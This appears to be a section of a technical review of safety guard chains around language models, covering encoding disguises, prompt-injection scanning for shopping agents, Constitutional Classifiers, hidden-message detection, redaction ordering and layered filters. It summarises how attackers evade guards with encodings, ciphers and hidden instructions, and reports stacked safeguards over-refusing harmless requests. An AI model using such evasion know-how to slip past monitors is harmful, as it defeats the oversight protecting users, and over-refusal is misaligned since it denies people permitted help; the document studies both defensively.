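Guards are often much simpler than the models they protect, because they have to run fast and use little compute. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, built a guard for AP2, a protocol that lets software agents shop and pay on people's behalf. Merchants write the product descriptions these agents read, and can hide instructions in them. The guard scans the descriptions using keywords, fixed patterns and a measure of similarity to harmless descriptions.

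| Form of the hidden instruction | Did the scanner catch it without a decoding step? |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic or Greek homoglyphs | yes |
| Zero-width characters | yes |
| HTML character codes | yes |
| Full-width Latin letters | yes |
| Ordinary prose in six languages | yes |
| Code blocks and HTML comments | yes |
| Pieces spread over several fields | partly |
| Base64 | no |
| URL encoding | no |

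As expected, the scanner caught changes to single characters and text that was wrapped in something, but it missed two formats that rewrite the message. Louck and colleagues report only these verdicts, not detection rates, so the table doesn't show how reliably the scanner catches the forms marked "yes". They did not test encodings inside other encodings.

A language model used as the scanner could probably read Base64. Louck and colleagues ruled out using one because a model call takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, while their entire defence needs about 20 milliseconds for a typical purchase. They recommend adding decoders to the scanner instead.

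### Decoding and scanning again

Louck and colleagues propose handling nested encodings with a loop that applies each decoder until the text stops changing and scans the result at every level. This is compatible with the rule against decoding twice as long as the scanner decodes copies and then discards them. The application still decodes its input once, and the scanner uses the copies only to check how the model might interpret the text.

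With Base64 and URL encoding, the loop has to end because each decoding shortens the text, as each pass of the deletion loop does. Four characters of Base64 become three bytes, and the three characters of %2F become one. This argument fails for other formats. Compressed data can expand enormously when unpacked, so the scanner needs a size limit. ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, restores the original when applied twice, so a loop would alternate for ever between two versions of any text containing letters.

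The scanner must also guess which parts of a message are encoded. For example, the word "food" is valid Base64 and decodes to three meaningless bytes. A scanner that kept only the final result would discard the plain English and check gibberish, so the scanner has to check the text at every level of decoding.

Decoding depth also needs a limit, because a scanner that doesn't know which encodings a sender used, or in what order, may have to try every sequence. Five decoders and three levels give up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 decoded copies of one message, although most decoders will reject most texts. If a text still decodes into something new at the limit, the scanner should refuse it.

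Even a decoding loop without limits would decode only the formats on its list. It would miss a code that the message itself defines, and it might miss an instruction whose pieces are harmless until the model puts them together.

### Blocking encoded text

A guard can also reject encoded text without decoding it. Recognising that a passage is in Base64 is easier than judging its contents.

AWS News Feed's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) summarizes how AWS's guard layer combines this with other checks. The summary names Base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 and Morse code as typical disguises and lists three layers of defence:

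- filters on the text that the model generates
- prompt-attack detection aimed at encoded output
- a "zero-tolerance" rule that treats encoded content as a forbidden topic, the same feature AWS suggests for tag characters

None of the three is a decoding step. The output filters can catch a plain answer to an encoded request. The prompt-attack layer presumably covers requests for an encoded answer, which the output filters might miss. But AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that this layer does not check untagged text for prompt attacks, so developers who call a model through either of two standard operations must tag the user's input.

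The zero-tolerance rule is the strictest of the three and inconveniences honest users the most. As Maddula points out, programmers routinely paste configuration files, error logs and Base64 strings into models. The rule would cause almost no trouble for a delivery company's chatbot, but it would make a coding assistant very frustrating. The type of traffic also made a large difference to the scanner by Louck and colleagues, which blocked none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts but 6 of 50 deliberately varied harmless texts, including two because they contained code and words about payment.

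Blocking also can't catch a disguised message that uses ordinary words with agreed meanings, and those meanings may have been agreed several messages earlier. AWS has begun to address the problem of meanings agreed earlier. According to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), on 29 November the company announced checks that take the system prompt and earlier turns into account. The announcement gave no figures on how well they work.

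Filter designers may have more pressing problems than encoding. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* reports an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's security researchers of prompts recovered from real attackers' computers. The attackers mostly just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. This is good evidence about attackers who face little resistance, but weaker evidence about applications with a strong guard, where the easy approach fails and an attacker has a reason to try something else.

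### Judging the answer together with the question

The best-documented tests against determined attackers come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two guards for the company's Claude models, one for prompts and one for answers. Claude generated the training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The research concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

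Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a public trial, 339 people then spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. Some of the most successful approaches used ciphers and encodings to hide the answer from the answer classifier.

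Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced part of the weakness to judging the prompt and the answer separately. An answer made of innocent words can be harmful if the prompt gave those words other meanings, and a classifier that reads only the answer can't detect this. The Anthropic researchers therefore tested an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches as the model generates it, with the prompt still in view. The existing prompt classifier could do this without special training.

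Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate per attempt fell by more than half, but at the older rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced only about four, so chance could explain much of the difference. The two systems also protected different Claude models. The time testers took to find universal jailbreaks is more persuasive evidence. They found four for the older design, after 27 hours on average by their own account, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

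The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by putting a small classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't lead to a refusal, so the small classifier can be oversensitive. About a tenth of the traffic reached the second stage.

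The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the target model already produces while it works. For each token, the probe multiplies these numbers (a) by learned weights (w), adds a constant (b) and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the sums over several consecutive tokens so that a single odd token would not cause a whole exchange to be flagged. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a larger classifier, which evaluates them together with a probe.

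A probe reads the target model's internal activations, so it doesn't have to decode the message itself. If the model has decoded a request, its activations may reflect the request's meaning, however the text was encoded. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that activations are harder to manipulate than the model's output, and reports that probes and ordinary classifiers catch different things. It doesn't give separate results for encoded requests, so the advantage for encodings is plausible but unproven. Developers who reach a model only through an API can't build such a probe, because they can't see the activations.

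| System | What it judges | Refusals of harmless requests | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers | prompt and answer separately | 0.38 percentage points more | 23.7% |
| 2026 final system | prompt and answer together, plus internal numbers | 0.05% | about 1% |

The refusal figures come from different periods and models. The 2025 increase was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 2026 figure comes from a month when the system ran alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drop in compute is too large for these differences to matter much.

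In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the final system and no universal jailbreak. That doesn't prove none exists. Paid participants also found none in the preceding version, which lacked the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The published tests cover only the weapons topics. A classifier for fraud or private data would need its own rules and tests.

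Disguising a message also has a drawback for the attacker, because the model answers less accurately. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, and it normally answered 74% correctly. Under two disguises of the kind that had evaded the older classifiers, its score fell to 49% and 32%. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

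### Checking an action instead of a text

An agent's output may be an action, such as a purchase or a file deletion, which a program can check without interpreting language. For this reason, Louck and colleagues treat their text scanner as a secondary defence. Their main defence records every product and price the agent was shown, then compares that record with the cart the agent is about to pay for. It rejects items the agent was never shown, changed prices, excessive quantities and incorrect totals. Encoding an instruction in Base64 doesn't help an attacker evade these checks, because they apply only to the cart. In their tests, the cart checks stopped all seven kinds of tampering and rejected none of 68 legitimate carts.

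The comparison can't detect a bad choice among genuine offers. If a merchant falsely claims that the cheaper shoes are out of stock, the agent may buy the more expensive pair at the displayed price, and every number will be correct. Such claims succeeded 73% of the time with one of Google's small Gemini models. They needed no encoding and contained no instruction for a scanner to find. The defence can only ask the customer to confirm the higher price, unless the customer has already set a budget.

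## When does redaction or cleaning blind a later check?

Redaction or cleaning can remove the evidence that a later check needs. The guard then misjudges the text, even though it reads exactly what goes to the target model. Checking that final text avoids early validation (CWE-179 in MITRE's list), which is checking a text before a later step changes it, but it doesn't restore the missing evidence.

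This can happen in four ways:

- Redaction hides words that a classifier needs in order to understand the rest of the message.
- Cleaning erases the signs that somebody tampered with the text.
- Cleaning produces text unlike the examples a classifier learned from, so its verdicts shift.
- The system logs only the cleaned text, so nobody can find out later what actually arrived.

### Redaction that hides context

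Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's guard layer, can replace private data with a label for its type, such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* includes age among the types of personally identifiable information (PII). Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I am 12 years old. How do I open a betting account?" If a chain masks the age first, the next guard receives "I am {AGE}. How do I open a betting account?" An adult could have sent that message, so a guard meant to protect children has no basis for blocking it.

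Masking can remove evidence of fraud in the same way, because the list also covers e-mail addresses, web addresses and IP addresses. Link reputation checks, one of the layers that caught the tag-character phishing campaign, would fail if the filter received {URL} in place of every link.

The choice of placeholder affects how much context survives. Kong's gateway, which companies put between their applications and outside models, offers two kinds. The first is a numbered placeholder that gives identical values the same number, so a later classifier can still link two mentions of the same person. The second is an invented value of the same type, such as "Amir" for "John". This keeps the sentence natural but could mislead a check that depends on the real value.

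AWS's *Protect sensitive data in RAG applications with Amazon Bedrock* recommends type labels over a repeated mask character for documents that a chatbot will search. Using the same mask characters in many documents would make the search results worse. A classifier probably benefits from labels too, since {EMAIL} is more informative than a row of asterisks. But a type label can't show whether an address belonged to a real bank or an imitation.

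An earlier cleaning step can remove context that the redactor needs. AWS's detector of private data may classify the same string of digits as a user ID or an encryption key identifier, depending on the surrounding words. AWS therefore advises developers to provide plenty of context and avoid submitting single words or short phrases. Stripping headings or field labels before redaction could leave a bare number that the detector fails to flag as private.

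### Cleaning that erases the signs of tampering

Microsoft found that tag characters outside a flag emoji are strong evidence of abuse. A sanitizer that silently deletes them protects the model from the hidden text, but makes the message look ordinary to every later check. Losing this evidence may not affect how that one message is handled, but it matters if the visible text is also suspicious or the same sender tries again, because the system has no record that anything was wrong.

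A check for tampering therefore has to read the raw text, or the sanitizer has to report what it removed. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a chain that scans first. Their system looks for secret messages hidden in a language model's answers using a code that the sender and receiver agreed on. If a scanner finds suspicious invisible characters in the raw answer, a sanitizer deletes them. In 160 pairs of answers, each with one clean answer and one containing a message in invisible characters, the scanner made no mistakes, and deleting the characters destroyed every message.

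If the sanitizer had run first, it would still have destroyed the messages, but the scanner would have reported 160 answers as clean. The perfect score applies only to the invisible characters in this test. Dimgba and Williams note that removal rules would need testing on legitimate formatting and multilingual text before deployment.

### Cleaning only what a detector flags

Running the detector first preserves the evidence. The sanitizer can then clean only the texts that the detector flags, which can avoid damaging ordinary text, but any text the detector misses goes uncleaned.

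Dimgba and Williams measured this with two codes that hide messages in ordinary words. In one, the sender controls the model's choice of each token. In the other, the sender chooses between synonyms, and each choice stands for a 0 or a 1. They sanitized both by having a small language model rephrase the answer. They took 104 answers, made a version of each for every type of hidden message, and compared rewriting everything with rewriting only what a detector flagged. They ran the detector at a sensitive setting and at a strict one meant to flag only 1% of clean answers.

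| Type of answer (104 of each) | Clean everything | Clean if the sensitive detector flags it | Clean if the strict detector flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message in token choices | 104 stopped | 104 stopped | 51 stopped |
| Message in synonyms | 103 stopped | 72 stopped | 1 stopped |
| Message in invisible characters | 104 stopped | 104 stopped | 104 stopped |
| No hidden message | 104 processed | 35 processed | 1 processed |

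The synonym row shows the problem most clearly. The same rewriter stopped 103 messages when it ran on everything and one when it depended on the strict detector. If a detector flags a share *d* of the messages and the sanitizer destroys a share *r* of those flagged, the chain stops

d × r

of them. With the strict detector, *d* was 1/104. A better rewriter could not have helped, because it would have received only that one message.

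The strict setting gave complete protection against one code and almost none against another. Averaging can obscure this gap. The setting triggered cleaning for half of the answers with hidden messages (156 of 312), which could be mistaken for moderate protection against all of them.

The synonym messages were also only one to four bits each, so the detector had few changed words to find. A longer message would need more substitutions and might be easier to detect. A message counted as "stopped" if the receiver's decoder could not recover all of it, so some information may still have gotten through.

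Cleaning everything would have closed the gap, but it would also have rewritten every honest answer. In a separate test with 48 clean answers, the system rewrote 16. The rewritten answers had an average similarity to the originals of 0.960, where 1 means identical, and the lowest scored 0.924. The average across all 48 was higher, at 0.987, because it included the 32 unchanged answers. These scores may be too high, because the same small model did the rewriting and measured the similarity. A high score also does not show that the rewrite kept every fact or line of code.

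Whether a sanitizer should wait for a detector depends on how much damage the sanitizer can do. Deleting misplaced tag characters does almost no harm to legitimate users, so a chain can do it every time and also raise an alert. Rephrasing can change the meaning of an answer, so there is good reason to run a detector first. But developers then have to test the detector and rewriter together, because testing the rewriter alone would have shown 99% success for synonyms.

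### Cleaning that shifts a classifier

A classifier learns from examples, and cleaning can make real text look different from those examples. The two most useful measurements come from a detector of AI-written text and a tool that looks for security flaws in code, so their percentages don't apply to a chatbot's guard, though the mechanism probably does.

*DeBERTa-ConPara*, published in October 2026, tested normalization separately when preparing the detector's training examples and at inference, when the finished detector judges a text. One of its training collections, RAID, contains the same articles in several disguised versions, including ones with homoglyphs, zero-width spaces and altered spacing. Normalization turned those three kinds of version back into the original articles, so the next step, which removed duplicates, deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct texts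 remained, a loss of 35.4%.

The researchers had removed the examples that the detector could have learned from to handle disguised text. The table shows how much AI-written text each combination caught with false alarms allowed on 1% of human writing.

| Training examples | Text at inference | AI-written text detected |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% |
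| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% |

Almost all the difference came from two disguises. When trained on normalized text and run on raw text, the detector caught 11.05% of the texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training it on raw text instead raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%. Training it on raw text and normalizing the text at inference raised both to 96.98%, the same rate as for undisguised text.

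The best result came from training the detector on raw text and testing it on cleaned text. The raw collection included many undisguised articles, so cleaned text resembled some of the training data. A detector trained only on cleaned text failed on disguised text because its training data contained no disguises. Normalization at inference made no difference on two other test collections, which contained no Unicode disguises.

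The comparisons between raw and normalized text at inference are fairly solid because they use the same trained detector. The comparison between 94.5% and 96.6% is weaker because it involves two detectors, each trained once, and repeated runs of one configuration differed by up to 10.7 percentage points. The normalized training set was also smaller, which could account for part of the difference. All the tests were in English.

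A guard's developers should keep disguised examples in its training data even if the chain will normalize every message in deployment. These examples give some protection if the normalizer misses something or if somebody later removes the normalizer from the chain.

Cleaning at inference had a less predictable effect on code. Sun, Oprea and Wong found in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (February 2026) that edits that leave a program working can make language models overlook security flaws they would otherwise report. As a defence, the researchers stripped comments and preprocessor lines (instructions that a compiler handles before it translates the code). This completely stopped three of the five kinds of edit and had no effect on the other two.

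Stripping comments also changed the verdicts on untampered code. Out of 5,000 functions with real flaws, Llama 3.1 8B correctly reported 1,552 before stripping and 1,685 afterwards, an increase of 8.6%. The increase was 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 0.1% for CodeAstra, a model built for this task. Comments don't affect what a program does, so a detector that relied only on what the code does would have given the same answers with and without them.

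In this test the shift was mostly an improvement. On 500 functions without flaws, false alarms fell for three of the five models and rose slightly for the other two. Sun and colleagues still treat the shift as a weakness of the defence, because nobody could have predicted its size or direction for a given model. The totals may also hide losses, since Llama could have a net gain of 133 and still miss some flaws that it found only with the comments present. A developer who adds a cleaning step in front of an existing classifier therefore needs to remeasure the classifier's error rates and perhaps reset its threshold.

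Removing comments can also remove content that a guard is meant to detect. In its Standard tier, AWS's guard layer searches for harmful content inside code comments, names and strings. If a chain strips comments from the copy it checks but delivers the original, the filter can't detect harmful content in the delivered comments.

### Logs that keep only the cleaned text

Investigators sometimes check a text months after it arrived. If the log contains only cleaned text, they can't tell whether a sanitizer removed a hidden instruction, mangled a harmless message or did nothing. They also can't reproduce a fault by rerunning the sanitizer on the logged text, because an idempotent sanitizer won't change that text again and the test will pass.

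Microsoft could track the tag-character campaign's rise day by day because its search rule matched the tag characters. In a log written after those characters were removed, the campaign would have looked like millions of ordinary loan offers.

If a developer turns on AWS's logging of model requests, the log's input field always contains the original request, even when the guard layer masked private data before the model received it. The diagnostic trace also returns the original value of each match so that the application can use it. This preserves the evidence but leaves private data unmasked in the log and the trace. AWS recommends a separate feature for protecting sensitive data in logs, which developers have to set up themselves.

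Teams can expose less private data by logging what each step changed without the private values, for example "removed 40 tag characters at position 112" or "replaced 2 e-mail addresses". Such a log is enough to reveal tampering and count similar cases, but a team that wants to rerun the chain to reproduce faults still needs the raw text, preferably kept for a short time and readable by few people.

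### How products order masking and checks

Vendors of guard software disagree on whether to mask private data before or after checking for harmful content. The table below compares five products. The sources are SAP's *Exploring Use Cases for the Orchestration Service*, Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence*, AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, OpenAI's documentation for its Guardrails toolkit, and TrueFoundry's documentation for its gateway.

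| Product | What happens to a prompt on its way to the model |
|---|---|
| SAP | masks private data, then checks the masked prompt for harmful content |
| Cloudera | matches keywords, then masks private data, then runs checks that use a language model |
| AWS | runs all filters at the same time |
| OpenAI | masks private data and moderates content before the model starts, and looks for jailbreaks while it runs |
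| TrueFoundry | masks private data, then runs the remaining checks alongside the model |

SAP's orchestration runs its steps in a fixed order, which SAP says ensures security, data integrity and compliance, although developers can turn off or adjust individual steps. According to SAP's *Introduction to Orchestration*, each step's output is the next step's input. Masking runs before the content filter, so the filter can't check anything that masking has removed.

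Cloudera compromises by running its keyword filter on the original text and the checks that judge meaning after masking. This order seems backwards for the betting example, because a person's age is of little use in keyword filtering but is necessary for judging meaning.

AWS runs its filters in parallel to save time, so the content filters presumably read unmasked text, and masking can't hide anything from them. They also don't check the masked text that goes to the model, but this risk is small when masking only replaces a name with a label.

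TrueFoundry and OpenAI run parallel checks while the model is already working on the prompt. TrueFoundry's gateway cancels the model's request if a check fails. Its documentation doesn't specify whether those checks receive the raw prompt or the masked one, so a developer should test this before relying on them. TrueFoundry advises starting in an audit mode, which logs violations without blocking requests. A team could use this mode to compare the checks' verdicts with masking on and off.

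The same setting can also behave differently depending on the model's provider. Redpanda's gateway masks private data in a prompt and sends the prompt on if the model runs on Amazon Bedrock. With other providers, it blocks the whole request if it detects private data. A company that moved from Bedrock to another provider would therefore have these prompts blocked instead of masked, without having edited its policy.

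The order of filters doesn't matter for text that a filter never reads. AWS's masking skips the inputs a model passes to a tool and the results the tool returns, so a customer's address in a database result would reach the model unmasked.

### Should a chain redact first or check first?

The strongest reason to redact first is privacy. Many companies buy their guards from other companies, so checking a raw message means sending it to one more outside company. SAP gives Microsoft's Azure Content Safety as an example of its content filter, and TrueFoundry's gateway connects to more than a dozen outside providers. Masking first keeps most names and card numbers from these providers, though the redactor will miss some private data.

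Checking before masking has the advantage of giving the guard all the evidence. How much this matters depends on the guard's task. An attempt to override a model's instructions usually looks the same with the names removed, but a check for fraud or under-age users may depend on the details that masking hides. None of these vendors' pages gives figures for how masking affects later checks, so developers have to measure the effect on their own traffic.

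Running the check on the company's own computers removes much of the conflict, because the privacy argument is about who reads the raw text. Kong's redaction service can run in a container that the company operates. A small guard could run in the same place and read the raw message without disclosing it to anyone new. The chain would run its local checks on the raw text, then mask private data before calling outside services.

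If the only suitable guard is an outside service, a company can mask less of the data it sends. AWS lets developers choose an action for each type of private data, so they could mask names and card numbers but leave ages visible. With a custom redactor, they could also hide the part of an e-mail address before the @ sign and keep the domain, which a fraud check needs most.

### Checking both copies

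A chain can also inspect both the raw and the cleaned text, as *Unvalidated Trust* recommends, by running the same guard on each and blocking the message if either copy fails. The raw copy preserves context and signs of tampering, while the cleaned copy reveals words hidden by a disguise. The *DeBERTa-ConPara* results suggest that checking the cleaned copy can help. Even the detector trained on disguised examples caught only 73.80% of texts with zero-width spaces before cleaning, compared with 96.98% after.

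The cost is more false alarms. If the guard wrongly flags a share *a* of harmless messages in raw form and a share *b* in cleaned form, the combined rate *f* lies between the larger of the two and their sum:

max(a, b) ≤ f ≤ a + b

If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages when checking each copy, the chain would wrongly block between 1% and 2% of them. The rate would be near 1% if the guard made the same mistakes on both copies.

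The extra computing can be modest because the chain can skip the second check when the two copies are identical. Normalization leaves most English messages unchanged, and masking changes only those with private data. Disagreement between the verdicts is also useful. If only the cleaned copy fails, a disguise may have hidden something in the raw copy. If only the raw copy fails, cleaning may have removed the harmful part or the evidence of it.

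The cleaned copy must be the exact text that the target model will receive, or the chain repeats the fault in OpenClaw's boundary markers. Sending the raw copy to an outside guard would bring back the privacy problem, so the check on the raw copy is best run locally.

Checking the text both before and after cleaning helps only if the guard catches something in one version that it misses in the other. Adding more protective steps may not help either, because they can fail together. Several protections, including link redaction, failed in CVE-2025-32711, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched in 2025.

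## Does adding or reordering filters make a chain safer?

An added filter may catch what another one misses, but only if the two fail on different inputs. If both miss the same messages, the second adds delay and false alarms but little protection.

### The formula for joint failure

Suppose that two guards read the same text and either can block it. A harmful message then gets through only if both miss it. If their evasion rates are p₁ and p₂, the share of harmful messages that gets past both is

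p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the guards' failures. It is 0 when one guard is just as likely to fail whether or not the other does, and positive when both tend to miss the same messages.

Suppose one guard misses 20% of harmful messages and another misses 10%. If their failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so 2% get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, this rises by 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06, so 8% get past both, four times as many as when failures are independent.

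The better guard alone would have missed 10%, so in the correlated case adding the weaker guard only reduces the miss rate to 8%. At a correlation of two thirds, the highest possible with these rates, the weaker guard adds nothing, because it misses everything the better one misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, take this formula from older research on combining classifiers. They point out that people who recommend layered safeguards for language models usually assume the filters fail independently because they work in different ways. According to their review, nobody had measured whether any pair of filters does fail independently.

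### How much each extra guard adds

In tests, combining guards helped, but the benefit shrank as more were added. Luo and Han (2026) tested many combinations in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, using two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and five attacks that had worked well on unprotected models. The table shows the largest reduction in attack success they measured for each number of guards.

| Number of guards | Guards on the input | Guards on the output |
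|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 87.6% |

The fourth guard added about one percentage point in either position. Extra guards also made answers to ordinary requests slightly worse. Quality loss, as judged by a language model, was 9.6% with the best single input guard and 11.5% with all four.

Some additions gave no extra protection. A safety reminder inserted into the prompt cut attack success by 18.1% when it was the only defence. Two output guards cut attack success by 83.7% with or without the reminder in front of them, but adding it increased the loss of answer quality from 7.4% to 9.2%.

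Luo and Han did not choose attacks to exploit particular guards, so their figures probably overstate how well the combinations work. An attacker who knew which guards were running could look for a weakness they share.

### When order matters

If every step only blocks or passes a message, the order can't change which messages get through, because a message must pass every step. Order affects safety once a step changes the text.

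The formula also stops applying at that point, because it assumes that both guards read the same input. Redaction can hide evidence that a later check needs. Suppose the second guard misses 10% of harmful messages in their raw form but 30% after redaction. Even if the guards fail independently, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of harmful messages would then get past both, not 2%. Testing the second guard on raw text would not reveal this.

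Luo and Han tested one pair of text-changing steps in both orders. One step adds the safety reminder to the prompt, and the other adds ten examples of refusals.

| Order | Cut in attack success | Loss of answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder, then examples | 21.9% | 9.7% |
| Examples, then reminder | 30.5% | 13.9% |

Putting the examples first gave more protection but worse answers. Adding a third step to the other order raised its protection to only 27.6%, less than the examples-first order achieved with two steps.

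About two thirds of the difference between the orders came from a single attack on GPT-3.5, which succeeded for 22% of harmful requests with the examples first and 78% with the reminder first. On Vicuna, the same attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in both orders. An order that works well for one model may therefore not help another.

The same is true of protections that developers train into a model instead of placing around it. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) reports that the earlier and later protections conflicted in 57 of 144 ordered pairs. Some pairs conflicted in one order but not in the other. In one ordered pair, the later protection weakened the earlier one in a small model but strengthened it in a larger one.

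### Seven safeguards in one chain

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, from August 2026, looks most closely at how a whole chain behaves. They put seven safeguards around two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, always in this order:

1. a filter for text that the target model finds improbable
2. a statistical check for odd tokens
3. two probes, which read the target model's internal activations at an early and a middle layer
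4. a guard model with 8 billion parameters
5. a system prompt that encourages the target model to refuse
6. a step that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse

The experiments used 100 harmful requests, and the main ones were repeated three times. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker knew the defence and adjusted to it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed write that "the same seven components in a different sequence are a different system." They tested only one of the 5,040 possible orders, so their results show how safeguards combine but not whether another order would have been safer.

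The study separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Do the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker adapts to each one separately?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the complete chain?

Only the second question is about two guards reading the same text, which the formula requires. The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others.

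#### Apparent shared weaknesses

When the attacker adapted to each safeguard separately, the safeguards seemed to share many weaknesses. On Vicuna, the correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.488 to 0.646.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then compared repeated runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards. The average correlation between these runs was 0.620. The study calls this the null correlation, the level to expect when safeguards play no part. No pair of safeguards exceeded it by more than 0.026, which is far less than the measurement uncertainty.

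The correlations arise mainly because a model gives in to some harmful requests more easily than to others, which accounted for 71% of the average correlation between these pairs. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that two filters share a blind spot, unless the developer also knows the null correlation.

The test on identical prompts also showed that the correlation between filters can mislead. Of 800 attack prompts, the guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30 and the odd-token check 7. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, which is the only reason their correlation was 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also running the same prompts without any safeguard, which makes an inactive filter easy to spot.

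#### The complete chain

The researchers predicted how well a chain would work by counting the requests that got past every one of its safeguards when each was tested separately. They compared this prediction with the result of an attack on the assembled chain.

| Chain | Predicted attack success | Measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Vicuna | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six without the guard model, Vicuna | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
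| Six without the guard model, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

With the guard model present, attacks succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison. Without it, the chain was clearly weaker than predicted on both models. Six safeguards together still beat the best single one on Vicuna, but not on Llama-2. Four pairs tested on Vicuna also did no better than their stronger members.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards, but chance could explain much of it. An attack that depends partly on luck succeeds on somewhat different requests each time. On unprotected Vicuna it succeeded 74% of the time, and the correlation between runs was 0.620. By the joint-failure formula, two such runs would both succeed on only

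0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of the requests. The prediction method would treat this fall from 74% to 67% as protection, although no safeguard was present. Its errors for the four pairs were about the same size, between 6.7 and 8.7 percentage points. Whichever explanation is right, multiplying or combining separate test results makes a chain look safer than it is.

#### A guard that worked against one attack

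The guard model by itself cut attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards in the chain made no clear difference.

A second kind of adaptive attack changed the ranking of the safeguards. It succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, with only about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first attack. It succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard model barely helped. The system prompt that encourages refusal had been useless against the first attack, but it cut the second attack's success rate to 7%.

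A developer who had tested only the first attack would have kept the guard model and perhaps removed the system prompt. But each safeguard helped against an attack that defeated the other, which is a better argument for layers than any of the correlations. The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to current models, which are far more capable than either of these models.

### Refusals that appear only in combination

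Adding filters also increases refusals of harmless requests, though a request that several filters would wrongly refuse counts only once. If the filters don't affect one another, a chain refuses exactly the requests that at least one of its filters would refuse on its own.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards individually and as a chain on Vicuna, using 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Individually, the safeguards refused between 8% and 39% of the prompts, and 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The chain refused 83%, more than the 81% expected if the safeguards had made their mistakes independently.

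The 23 extra refusals were for prompts that no safeguard had refused in the separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to the combination of the system prompt and the voting step, the two steps that affect how the model answers. The system prompt made the model more likely to refuse, and the voting step then counted the model's answers under that prompt.

On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the chain refused all but two. Both sets test for excessive caution, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Luo and Han found much lower rates on two small models from 2026, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The most protective combination they recommend refused about 8%, a lighter pair of input guards refused 1.2%, and the models without guards refused none.

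### When one safeguard breaks or hides another

Safeguards can also interfere with one another through ordinary programming mistakes. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences for agents that store memories of past conversations. Three screened text before the agent stored it. The fourth, a "reranker", assessed each memory the agent retrieved and dropped any that seemed untrustworthy.

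The program combined the defences by wrapping each one around the next, with the memory store in the middle. The reranker was written to access the store directly, but another defence was in its place, so it failed with an error on every question. Bhowmik fixed this before the reported runs and warns that "a silent failure could have appeared to be a valid result".

This could easily have happened, because the study used only harmless conversations and two of the four defences never blocked anything. In such a test, a defence that has silently stopped working produces the same record as one that has found nothing to block. An earlier version of the code hid failures this way by treating text as safe if a call to the judging model still failed after several attempts. The corrected version stops the run instead.

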